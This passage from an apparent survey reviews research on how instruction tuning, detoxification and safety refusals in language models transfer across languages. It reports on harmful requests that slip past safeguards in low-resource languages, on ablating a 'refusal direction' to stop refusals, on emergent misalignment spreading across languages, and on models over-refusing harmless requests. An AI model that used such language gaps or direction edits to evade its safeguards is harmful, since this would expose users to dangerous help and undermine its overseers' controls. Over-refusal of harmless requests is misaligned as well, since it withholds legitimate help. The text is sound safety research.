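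### Following instructions

A pretrained language model continues text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer by training it on pairs of requests and good responses. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022) tuned BLOOM, a language model with up to 176 billion parameters, on English tasks. Its scores on new tasks in other languages also improved. Its score on choosing the right continuation of a text started close to chance and rose by more than half.

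The language of the instructions mattered a good deal. Another version of the model, BLOOMZ, was trained on tasks in 46 languages, but always with English instructions. It scored 53.0% on XNLI with English instructions and 40.4% with instructions that people had translated into the language of the test. When asked in a language other than English to judge a film review, BLOOMZ gave a relevant answer, but in English.

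XNLI questions still have right and wrong answers. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, came closer to testing behavior by using open-ended requests, such as writing an email or giving advice. They tuned LLaMA-2 13B, a model pretrained mostly on English, on either 15,000 or 1,000 English examples. Native or fluent speakers rated its responses to 30 requests per language on a scale from 0 to 2. In the table below, the "other" columns are averages over French, Portuguese and Russian.

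| Criterion | 15,000 examples: English | Other | 1,000 examples: English | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.77 | 1.35 | 1.60 | 0.94 |
| Right language | 2.00 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 1.27 |
| Fluency | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.25 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.80 | 1.46 | 1.83 | 1.16 |
| Logical coherence | 2.00 | 1.86 | 1.93 | 1.47 |
| Harmlessness | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.98 |

After training on 15,000 examples, the model usually answered requests in fluent French, Portuguese or Russian, but it got more facts wrong than in English. For instance, it explained the rules of sports popular in the United States well in English but often made them up in the other languages. Adding machine translations of the training examples made the model answer in the right language more often, but its factual accuracy outside English fell to 1.24, so a lack of practice in those languages probably doesn't explain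 the errors. The model seems to have learned to answer questions in French without getting better at recalling facts in French.

The model also met extra requirements in a request, such as "answer briefly" or "write in a scientific style", about as often in Russian (65%) as in English (62%). Exceptions included formatting an answer as a web page, which it did in 57% of attempts in English and 14% in Russian, though there were very few attempts. The near-perfect harmlessness scores are not evidence of transfer, because there are no scores from before the tuning and a request for an email gives a model little opportunity to do harm.

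Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, used a more multilingual model, Google's PaLM 2-S. They machine-translated 4,640 English examples into 11 languages and tuned 12 models, one per language including English. For each language, a larger PaLM 2 model then compared the other models' responses with those of the model tuned in that language. A score of 50 means the two did equally well. Every model transferred some ability to follow instructions to other languages. Even the model tuned on Hindi, which had the lowest average, scored above 30 in nine of the 11 other languages.

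English was the best single language to tune on, on average, with Italian and Spanish close behind. But only the English examples were originals, so part of the lead may come from better data. Replacing just 40 of the English examples with ones in other languages considerably improved responses in those languages. In a second experiment, with half of the languages left out of the tuning data, a similarly small change also improved responses in the omitted languages.

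### Answering in the wrong language

The two studies differ on how often English tuning makes a model answer in English. Shaham and colleagues found that their models consistently replied in the language of the request, but the LLaMA-2 model tuned on 1,000 English examples in the other study often did not. A high learning rate made the problem worse. Similarly, mT5-base often summarized Chinese or Korean text in English after English fine-tuning.

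English examples can't teach a model which language to answer in, because they fit "answer in English" and "answer in the user's language" equally well. This is a simple case of the under-specification described earlier. The model's behavior after pretraining probably determines which rule it follows, and PaLM 2 was pretrained on hundreds of languages. A few examples in other languages would rule out "answer in English", but that can't be the main reason they helped PaLM 2, because its models were already replying in the right language.

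Automatic judges can overrate a model's helpfulness outside English. GPT-3.5 scored the model tuned on 1,000 examples at 1.52, while people scored it at 0.94. Chirkova and Nikoulina attribute the difference to GPT-3.5's known bias toward long answers.

### Preferences from another language

Developers also train models on people's preferences between responses. They often do this with a reward model, which gives a response y to a request x a score r(x, y). One common method assumes that the probability of a person preferring response y₁ to y₂ is

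P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))),

and adjusts the scores to fit people's actual choices. The developer can then have the language model write several responses and keep the one with the highest score, or use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely.

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on ratings in one language and used them in another. They tested summarization in six languages and conversation in three. In the main experiments, the language model had already learned the task from examples in the target language, so only the ratings came from another language. Human judges preferred the resulting responses to those of the same model without a reward model, in the best case more than 70% of the time. Across the 30 pairs of different languages in summarization, the average win rate was 58.8% with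 PaLM 2 as the judge, where 50% would mean no improvement. Machine-translating the ratings and training a reward model on the translations did slightly worse, at 57.5%.

A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the same language. The proposed explanation is that a reward model learns quirks of its training data, such as scoring certain words highly. A Spanish language model can exploit the quirks of a Spanish reward model, but it rarely writes the English words that an English reward model scores highly. The direct evidence for this is slight, since a simple formula based on word counts explained 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores for text in its own language and 63% for text in another.

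It is also unclear how much the reward models had learned about quality. In conversation, some of them predicted people's choices less well than a rule based only on response length. They agreed with that rule in 72.6% of cases, more than the 56.6% expected by chance from their accuracy. A preference for longer or shorter text transfers easily between languages. The human judgments do show that the method improved responses, but mostly in qualities that English and Spanish readers would probably value alike. Wu and colleagues expect weaker transfer where good answers depend on culture.

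### Less toxic text

Li and colleagues reduced toxicity with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. They used 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless English continuations. The test prompts were mostly translations, and an automatic classifier scored the results. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. It also gives perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text and is lower for fluent text.

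| Model | Toxic before (%) | Toxic after (%) | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 | 3.9 | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 | 6.3 | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 | 14.5 | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 | 20.1 | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8 | 23.2 | 15.8 | 18.3 |

Toxicity fell by more than half in every model, but the models also became somewhat less fluent. The larger models probably improved less because the researchers trained under 2% of their parameters to save computing power.

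Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, examined seven models in 20 languages. They confirmed that English DPO lowers toxicity in other languages, but found larger side effects. Whenever the effect carried over, the model wrote less well in the other languages and more often failed to continue in the language of the prompt. In one case, Llama 3.1 stopped giving a toxic continuation to a German prompt but no longer wrote in German. The toxicity scores cover only text in the right language, so a switch to English counts as neither a success nor a failure and has to be measured separately. Some models often used the wrong language even without further training. Llama 3 continued ordinary sentences entirely in the right language only 15.1% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Llama 3.1, which Meta had deliberately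 trained on several languages.

Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) report results in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* that seem to contradict the success of English training. They tuned Aya Expanse 8B on 300 harmless sentences in one language at a time. The table shows how this changed the average toxicity score, out of 100, of its completions of toxic sentences.

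| | English | Spanish | German | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before tuning | 22.4 | 27.7 | 30.3 | 19.1 | 22.4 |
| Change after English tuning | +1.4 | −3.3 | −1.8 | −0.1 | +12.9 |
| Change after Spanish tuning | −8.4 | −16.2 | −16.8 | −5.7 | −7.9 |
| Change after Hindi tuning | +8.1 | +6.8 | +16.9 | +12.7 | +14.6 |

Tuning on English didn't make the model's English output less toxic, so there was no improvement to transfer. Tuning on Hindi made even its Hindi output more toxic. The method is probably to blame, because training a model to imitate harmless sentences doesn't show it what to avoid. Neplenbroek and colleagues also found that this kind of training did not reduce toxicity, while DPO did. Where the method did reduce toxicity, the reduction transferred unevenly. With Spanish in place of English in the formula for T, the transferred share was 1.04 for German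 and 0.35 for Hindi.

Training against stereotypes also carries over to other languages. Dymkiewicz and colleagues included a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information. Tuning a model on this test in one language raised its scores on the test in other languages by an average of 10.5 points, compared with 1.6 points across all kinds of task. The model's scores on unrelated tests fell by an average of 1.7 points.

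### One set of neurons for several languages

Li and colleagues traced the drop in toxicity to parts of the network that all the languages use. A language model has many layers, and each contains a block that adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the model's internal representation x of the text so far:

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ, where aⱼ = σ(kⱼ · x).

Each vector kⱼ detects a pattern. If x matches it, the function σ gives a large activation aⱼ, and the vector vⱼ then makes certain words more likely to come next. The researchers call each such unit a neuron.

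To find the neurons behind toxic text, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on mGPT's representations of English comments. They picked the 100 vectors vⱼ most closely aligned with the classifier's "toxic" direction, then kept the 36 whose neurons were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Many of these vectors promoted related words in several languages at once. One raised the probability of sexual terms in English, Spanish, Russian and French. The same neurons were active for toxic prompts in many of the other languages. Li and colleagues call this combination "dual multilinguality" because the neurons both detect a pattern and promote related words across languages.

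The researchers then lowered the activations of those 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in the model, which cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activations of four of them made the model continue the harmless opening "I want to" with obscenities in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. After English DPO, the 36 neurons were less active in every language. This is strong evidence that mGPT's toxicity in different languages has a common cause and that English training suppresses it. But mGPT is a small model, and the researchers did most of this analysis on it alone.

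The mechanism also suggests that transfer should be weak when mGPT represents a language very differently from English. The activation aⱼ depends on how well x matches kⱼ, so if a Korean insult is represented very differently from an English one, suppressing the neuron's response to English will have less effect on Korean. To test this, Li and colleagues took 200 toxic prompts with their translations and measured how often the English sentence closest to a translation in mGPT's representations was the original prompt. The correlation between this accuracy and the percentage fall in toxicity was 0.73. Spanish, Italian, Dutch and other close relatives of English had the highest accuracy and the largest falls in toxicity, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest falls.

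With 17 languages, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.9. The four weakest languages also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining, which could explain both their poor matches and their small improvements. Neplenbroek and colleagues found the same correlation in only some of their models, and a language's share of the pretraining data predicted transfer better. Shaham and colleagues studied the transfer of instruction following and found no significant link between transfer and either language similarity or the amount of pretraining text.

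Even if similar representations are associated with better transfer, making them more similar may not improve it. VECO 2.0, for example, made a large gain on retrieval but only small gains elsewhere. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) suggests that this happens because the changes needed for alignment can conflict with those needed for the task. Researchers also disagree about what the shared representations are. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) cites some studies in which models process other languages in a form biased toward English, and others in which the languages share grammatical structure.

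### Values that change with the language of the prompt

Released models don't always express the same values in every language. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares how far three models, including Claude and Gemini, favor personal independence over duty to family and community. It varies the language of the prompt and whether the user names a country. Naming a country shifted all three models' answers toward duty, by 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations. With the country held fixed, prompting in the local language instead of English moved Claude's answers further toward duty and Gemini's toward independence.

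Both companies' models thus responded to the language itself, but in opposite directions, so neither shift can simply reflect what speakers of those languages believe. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also casts doubt on that explanation. It finds that models' judgments on moral dilemmas vary with the language of the prompt, but that the links between these judgments and native speakers' moral values are few and inconsistent.

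Other evidence suggests that a model's default values are much the same across languages. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 21 models gave mostly secular answers that favored self-expression in every language tested except Hindi, where some, such as Llama 3.1 8B, gave more traditional answers. People within each country disagreed much more than the models did.

A model could express the same values in every language because developers trained them in English and they carried over, or because developers trained them separately in each language. A shift in values between languages does not necessarily mean that transfer failed, since a developer may want a model to adapt to its user. Deciding between these explanations would require training a preference for independence in English alone and measuring it in Hindi before and after.

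### Unwanted traits

If English training can suppress toxic text in Korean, it might also spread bad behavior to other languages. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example behaves badly in general. The original experiment trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces this and finds a stronger effect from incorrect advice. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, such as telling someone never to see a doctor.

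*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* tests whether emergent misalignment crosses languages. The researchers fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English text, then questioned it in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, to different degrees. The model seemed to have a single internal direction associated with misalignment, and the effect was strongest in languages whose representations overlapped most with that direction. This fits the account of toxicity in mGPT, except that here English training would be strengthening a shared feature instead of suppressing one.

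The measured differences between languages are less reliable than the finding that misalignment transfers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that recovery disappeared when they controlled for response length. Changes inside the network that others had linked to misalignment also didn't consistently match the model's behavior. Response length and fluency vary between languages too, so a lower rate of misalignment in Yoruba than in Portuguese could partly reflect shorter or less coherent answers. The harmful examples in the cross-lingual experiment were all in English, so it didn't test whether a few thousand bad examples in Hausa could make a model misbehave in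 English.

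## Does safety training in English hold in other languages?

*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, reports that models are rarely trained to decline harmful requests in languages other than English, and then only in a few with plenty of text. In the experiment described earlier, English preference tuning against toxic text did carry over to 17 languages. But a model has to understand what the user wants to refuse for the right reason, while it can avoid insults without understanding the request.

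### Refused, harmful or neither

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. A low refusal rate for harmful requests in Hausa, for example, may mean that safety training hasn't carried over. It may also mean that the model understands Hausa badly and responds with nonsense, which doesn't count as a refusal but doesn't help anyone do harm. The invented numbers below show how to tell these cases apart. Each column describes a model's responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

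| | English | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: refused | 95 | 60 | 60 | 95 |
| Harmful requests: harmful answer | 5 | 35 | 6 | 2 |
| Harmful requests: misunderstood or useless answer | 0 | 5 | 34 | 3 |
| Harmless requests: refused | 3 | 3 | 3 | 40 |

The model refuses 60% of harmful requests in both A and B. In A it gives harmful help 35 times, so its safety training has largely failed. In B it does so only six times, and most of its failures to refuse come from poor comprehension. In C the model refuses harmful requests as often as it does in English, but the last row shows that the training has not transferred successfully, because the model also refuses 40 of the 100 harmless questions, such as a nurse's question about the maximum dose of a painkiller.

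Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, sorted responses in this way. They machine-translated harmful English requests into other languages, translated GPT-4's responses back, and had GPT-4 label each response as harmful, harmless (a refusal) or irrelevant. They then calculated two rates:

- Harmful rate H = harmful / (harmful + refused)
- Following rate F = 1 − irrelevant / all responses

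In nine high-resource languages, at least 98% of GPT-4's responses were relevant, counting refusals, and at most 2% of those were harmful. In nine low-resource languages, 65% to 82% of responses were relevant, and 25% to 38% of those were harmful. In Kamba, a language of Kenya, the rates were 65% and 28%, so GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 18% of all requests, refused 47% and gave irrelevant answers to 35%. Someone who saw only the refusal rate might think that GPT-4 had helped with more than half of the requests. Some of the irrelevant answers may be due to translation errors, since a program translated the requests into Kamba and the responses out of it.

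Test sets meant to contain harmful requests can also give models credit for refusing harmless ones. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 requests in MultiJail, a test of refusals in ten languages, and it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details.

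### Controlled safety training

To find out where the difference between languages comes from, Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on an English safety dataset together with its translations into nine other languages, so every language had the same amount of safety data. They fine-tuned one version on example responses, then trained another with reinforcement learning, guided by a reward model. The table compares these with the original model and with Meta's own chat version, whose safety data Meta has not described in detail. Each figure is an average over five languages.

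| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

The original model was about equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages, so the large difference appeared only with safety training. Fine-tuning lowered the harmful rate by 20 points in high-resource languages and by 9.8 in low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning then undid much of this. The reward model is a likely reason, since it picked the better of two responses 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing.

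Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model in one language at a time. Training in a high-resource language, such as English, lowered the harmful rate only in high-resource languages. Training in a low-resource language helped in neither group, so poor transfer from English can't be the whole problem. They blame the small amount of low-resource text in pretraining, though bad translations of the training data are another plausible cause. Starting from a version of Llama 2 with more multilingual pretraining lowered the harmful rate after fine-tuning by 2.4 points in both groups, so the gap between them didn't narrow.

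Meta's chat version gave irrelevant answers to about 63% of requests in the low-resource languages. Multiplying the average rates suggests that it gave harmful answers to roughly 21% of all requests in those languages and 32% in the high-resource ones. The figure is lower for low-resource languages only because so many of the answers were irrelevant, which is why the following rate (the share of requests that get a relevant answer) matters. If a later version understood Hausa better but refused no larger share of the requests it understood, it would give more harmful answers.

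In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety training reaches languages that are missing from the training data. They trained Qwen3 8B on safety data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The table shows how often the model failed on MultiJail before and after two standard kinds of training: fine-tuning on example responses, and DPO, the method that reduced toxic text.

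| Language | In the training data? | Before | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | 12.7 | 3.8 | 8.9 |
| Bengali | Yes | 22.2 | 8.9 | 15.6 |
| Italian | No | 14.0 | 6.0 | 8.9 |
| Korean | No | 13.3 | 5.7 | 10.5 |
| Thai | No | 9.5 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Javanese | No | 19.7 | 35.9 | 23.2 |
| Swahili | No | 94.9 | 96.2 | 94.9 |

Fine-tuning more than halved failures in Italian, Korean and Thai without any examples in those languages, which is clear evidence of transfer. It didn't help in Swahili, and it seemed to make Javanese worse. On a second test, Javanese improved slightly, from 18.0% to 16.6%, while Swahili stayed at 97%, so the Swahili result is more reliable than the Javanese one. Together with the Llama 2 results, it suggests that safety training can spread to new languages if the model already knows them well, but often fails in languages with little text.

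### Released models

In 2023, *All Languages Matter* compared four widely used models and found that all of them gave more unsafe responses in other languages than in English. Small open models from 2024 had the same problem, to very different degrees. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three of them 572 translated harmful requests in 14 languages. They measured the percentage of requests that the models did not refuse, using an automatic classifier to judge English translations of the responses.

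| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Every model refused by far the least often in Yoruba. Korean has far more text online than Yoruba, but Llama still refused much less often in Korean than in German. These figures count every response that isn't a refusal, so useless answers probably inflate the Yoruba figures. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) used the same classifier on Qwen2.5 14B in Belarusian. The model failed to refuse about 24% of requests but gave harmful answers to only 16%.

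Zhang and colleagues found more varied results for commercial models. They collected 1.9 million responses to MultiJail from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, with ten attempts at each request, and used GPT-5.2 to judge them. Overall failure rates were 2.3% to 4.4% for Claude, 4.2% to 6.6% for GPT, 3.5% to 11.8% for Gemini, about 3% for DeepSeek and 5.3% to 28.1% for Grok. GPT models usually did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier work would predict. But Grok models failed most often in English, at 22.0% on average, and least often in Bengali, at 12.3%.

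Poor comprehension in Bengali could have produced the Grok result, so the researchers looked for responses that showed the model had misunderstood. They found these in only 2.2% of cases, and correcting for them changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. In a sample they read by hand, Grok typically complied at length in English and refused briefly in the other language. The researchers don't know why. A developer may have trained these models to be more willing to answer in English, but no experiment has tested that.

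Of the 61 configurations tested, 22 failed most often in English. The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, most of them run at several sampling settings, and 16 of the 22 are Grok configurations, so this doesn't mean that a third of all models behave this way.

To separate the possible causes of failure, Zhang and colleagues modeled the probability that model j responds safely to request i in language l as

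P(safe) = σ(α(i) × [θ(j) + δ(j, l) − β(i) − γ(l) − τ(i, l)]),

where σ converts any number into a probability. A model's general safety is θ, and δ is its advantage or disadvantage in a particular language. The request's difficulty in English is β, the general difficulty of the language is γ, and τ is any extra difficulty of that request in that language. The weight α is larger for requests that separate safer models from less safe ones more sharply.

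The extra difficulty τ outweighed the general effect of the language for 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but bad translations were common among the extreme cases. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", a harmless request. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated requests with extreme values of τ and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution.

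National AI safety institutes have also tested models jointly. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. Vij, Baek and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the exercise aimed to find out whether current safeguards hold up across languages and cultures. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* lists the languages as Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The tests covered violent crime, other crime, intellectual property, privacy and attempts to get around safeguards.

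The Frontier Model Forum reports that, across the exercise's more than 6,000 translated prompts, safeguards were consistently weakest against deliberate attempts to get around them, especially outside English. It also reports that automatic judges disagreed substantially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. This disagreement is a reason for caution about nearly all the figures in this section, because they come from automatic judges. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's judgments with people's on 300 responses and found at least 93% agreement on whether a response was safe. But their ten languages include neither Japanese nor Telugu, and for most of the languages the human judges relied on Google Translate.

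### One refusal direction or many?

Experiments inside models could explain why refusals fail in some languages, but two of them seem to contradict each other. In the first, Wang and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same internal signal to refuse in every language. The researchers averaged the model's internal vectors for harmful requests in language l and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

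r(l) = mean vector for harmful requests − mean vector for harmless requests.

They calculated this difference at many layers and token positions and chose the one with the strongest effect on refusals, which they call the refusal direction. When they removed the direction calculated from English requests from a model's vectors, the model stopped refusing almost entirely in every language where it had refused reliably before. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai requests had the same effect. Adding the English direction made models refuse more. With it added, Gemma 2 9B refused all the harmful requests in most languages, and the share it refused in Yoruba rose from 42% to 72%.

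Wang and colleagues conclude that models share a refusal direction across languages but separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, which weakens the refusal signal. On a score where 1 means perfect separation, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. Weaker separation doesn't fully explain the differences in refusal, because Llama scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German but refused very little in Yoruba and nearly everything in German.

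The second study is Oppong, Sahil and colleagues' *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which introduces a dataset called LoDNA. It contains harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, each in a literal translation that native speakers corrected and in a version they adapted to local culture. The researchers measured how much of the English direction appears in another language's difference vector:

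Retained share = [r(en) · r(l)] / [r(en) · r(en)].

The retained share is 100% if the two vectors are identical and 0% if they are at right angles. These are the percentages for the literal translations at layer 16.

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7 | −0.6 | 2.1 | −7.4 |
| Llama | 5.8 | −1.6 | −7.4 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6 | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 |

Only Llama in Swahili exceeds 10%. The culturally adapted requests gave similar results, so local wording doesn't seem to be the main problem. Native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili than in the other three languages, which suggests the measure reflects real differences in refusal.

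Oppong and colleagues argue that the models understand the requests but don't connect them to refusal. Part of their evidence is that the vectors for literal and adapted requests were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more. But both versions of a request are in the same language, so this doesn't show that the model gives a Twi request the same meaning as its English original. The vectors are also more alike because both were computed by subtracting the same set of harmless requests. Individual answers are better evidence, such as one in which Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent Swahili.

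Differences between the languages explain part of the conflict with Wang and colleagues. Their claim covers languages in which models already refuse reliably, and they tested none of the four LoDNA languages. Ivanova repeated their experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with three more languages: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse after she removed a direction calculated from each language.

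| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

The Belarusian direction worked almost as well as the English one, although Belarusian is a much smaller language than those Wang and colleagues used as sources. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not reliably reduce refusals, even in their own languages. A likely reason is that the model refuses so rarely in Bashkir that the difference between harmful and harmless requests contains little refusal signal.

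The choice of measure explains even more. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction was at right angles to the English one, so by LoDNA's measure Bashkir would have retained almost nothing. But removing the English direction cut the model's refusals in Bashkir from 12.1% to 2.3%, so most of those refusals depended on it. Adding the English direction reduced the share of Bashkir requests not refused from 88% to 41%. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir vectors matched the English direction best at layers 35 to 40, well after layer 30, where she took the English direction. A low retained share at one layer is therefore weak evidence that two languages have separate refusal mechanisms.

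The two studies may be measuring different steps of the same process. Removing or adding a direction tests whether it can control refusals once it is active, while LoDNA's measure shows whether a harmful request activates it. The models' behavior in both studies would fit an explanation in which each model has a way of refusing that is shared across languages, but harmful requests in Twi or Bashkir usually fail to trigger it.

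The results also depend on the model, since Swahili retained 27% of the English signal in Llama but had a negative share in Mistral. All of these models are small, and Ivanova tested only one. Her translations are least certain in Bashkir, which she checked using her knowledge of Russian and Turkish. A good test would apply both measures to the same models, using the LoDNA requests.

### Extending refusals to more languages

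The most direct remedy is to collect harmful requests and good responses in every language, but this is expensive, and poor translations can spoil the data. Qin and colleagues instead use self-distillation, in which the model's own English behavior guides its training in other languages. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model that receives a Javanese request, its English original, and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Javanese. The student is the same model, given only the Javanese request. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next word toward the teacher's. It gives more weight to words where the teacher's prediction is confident and the student's differs, as often happens at the start of a refusal.

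This method only requires translating requests, not writing responses. Qin and colleagues report that it made models safer than the standard methods they compared it with, including in languages outside the training data, and preserved general ability. But the student model still has to interpret the Javanese request on its own, so the method probably won't work in a language the model barely understands.

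*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, by Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), avoids gradual training altogether. The researchers first look for "safety neurons", a small set of units that respond very differently to harmful and harmless requests. Strengthening the English safety neurons made models safer in several languages, but by uneven amounts, and low-resource languages shared fewer of these neurons with English. They therefore calculate a change ΔW to the weights feeding the safety neurons that makes this sum as small as possible:

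‖X(harmful) ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X(harmless) ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖².

Here X(harmful) and X(harmless) contain the model's internal vectors for the two kinds of request, and D is the change needed to make the safety neurons respond to a harmful request as they do in English. The second term penalizes effects on harmless requests, and the third keeps ΔW small. With an added limit on the complexity of ΔW, a single calculation gives the best solution. In tests of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models in eight languages, Liang and colleagues report substantially fewer harmful responses in low-resource languages and a negligible loss of reasoning ability.

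A third method trains only the safety neurons. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, located these neurons separately in each language and found that under 0.3% of the total were shared with English. Switching off the shared neurons made models less safe in the other languages, while switching off the same number at random had little effect. The researchers then trained only the English safety neurons, using 802 harmful requests with safe responses in English and in translation, aiming to make requests in other languages activate more of the neurons that already produce refusals in English.

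In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended this idea from single neurons to pathways, the connections between safety neurons in successive layers. They compared the two methods with standard training on Gemma 2 9B. The table shows failure rates on MultiJail.

| Training method | English | Chinese | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 9.5 | 14.6 | 20.3 | 14.6 | 12.3 |
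| Fine-tuning | 2.9 | 4.4 | 13.0 | 23.2 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| DPO | 2.2 | 7.3 | 10.8 | 23.8 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Shared safety neurons | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Shared pathways | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

Standard training hardly changed the average failure rate, and failures in Bengali rose. Training the shared neurons cut the average by almost three-quarters, and training the pathways did slightly better. The team that developed the pathway method ran the comparison, and two of its members also worked on the neuron method, so an independent test would be valuable. Gemma 2 also started with fairly low failure rates in Bengali and Swahili, so the results don't show that these methods would work on a model that fails 95% of the time in Swahili, as Qwen3 8B did.

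Excessive refusal is a particular risk when every training example pairs a harmful request with a safe response, because a model could fit such data by refusing more often in Bengali whether or not the request is harmful. General ability tests are unlikely to reveal this, because mathematics problems and trivia questions don't sound dangerous. A better check would use harmless requests about medicines, weapons or crime in each language. Weight editing at least includes a penalty for changing the response to harmless requests, though the penalty's effect depends on which requests the researchers choose.

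### Recommendations for high-risk tests

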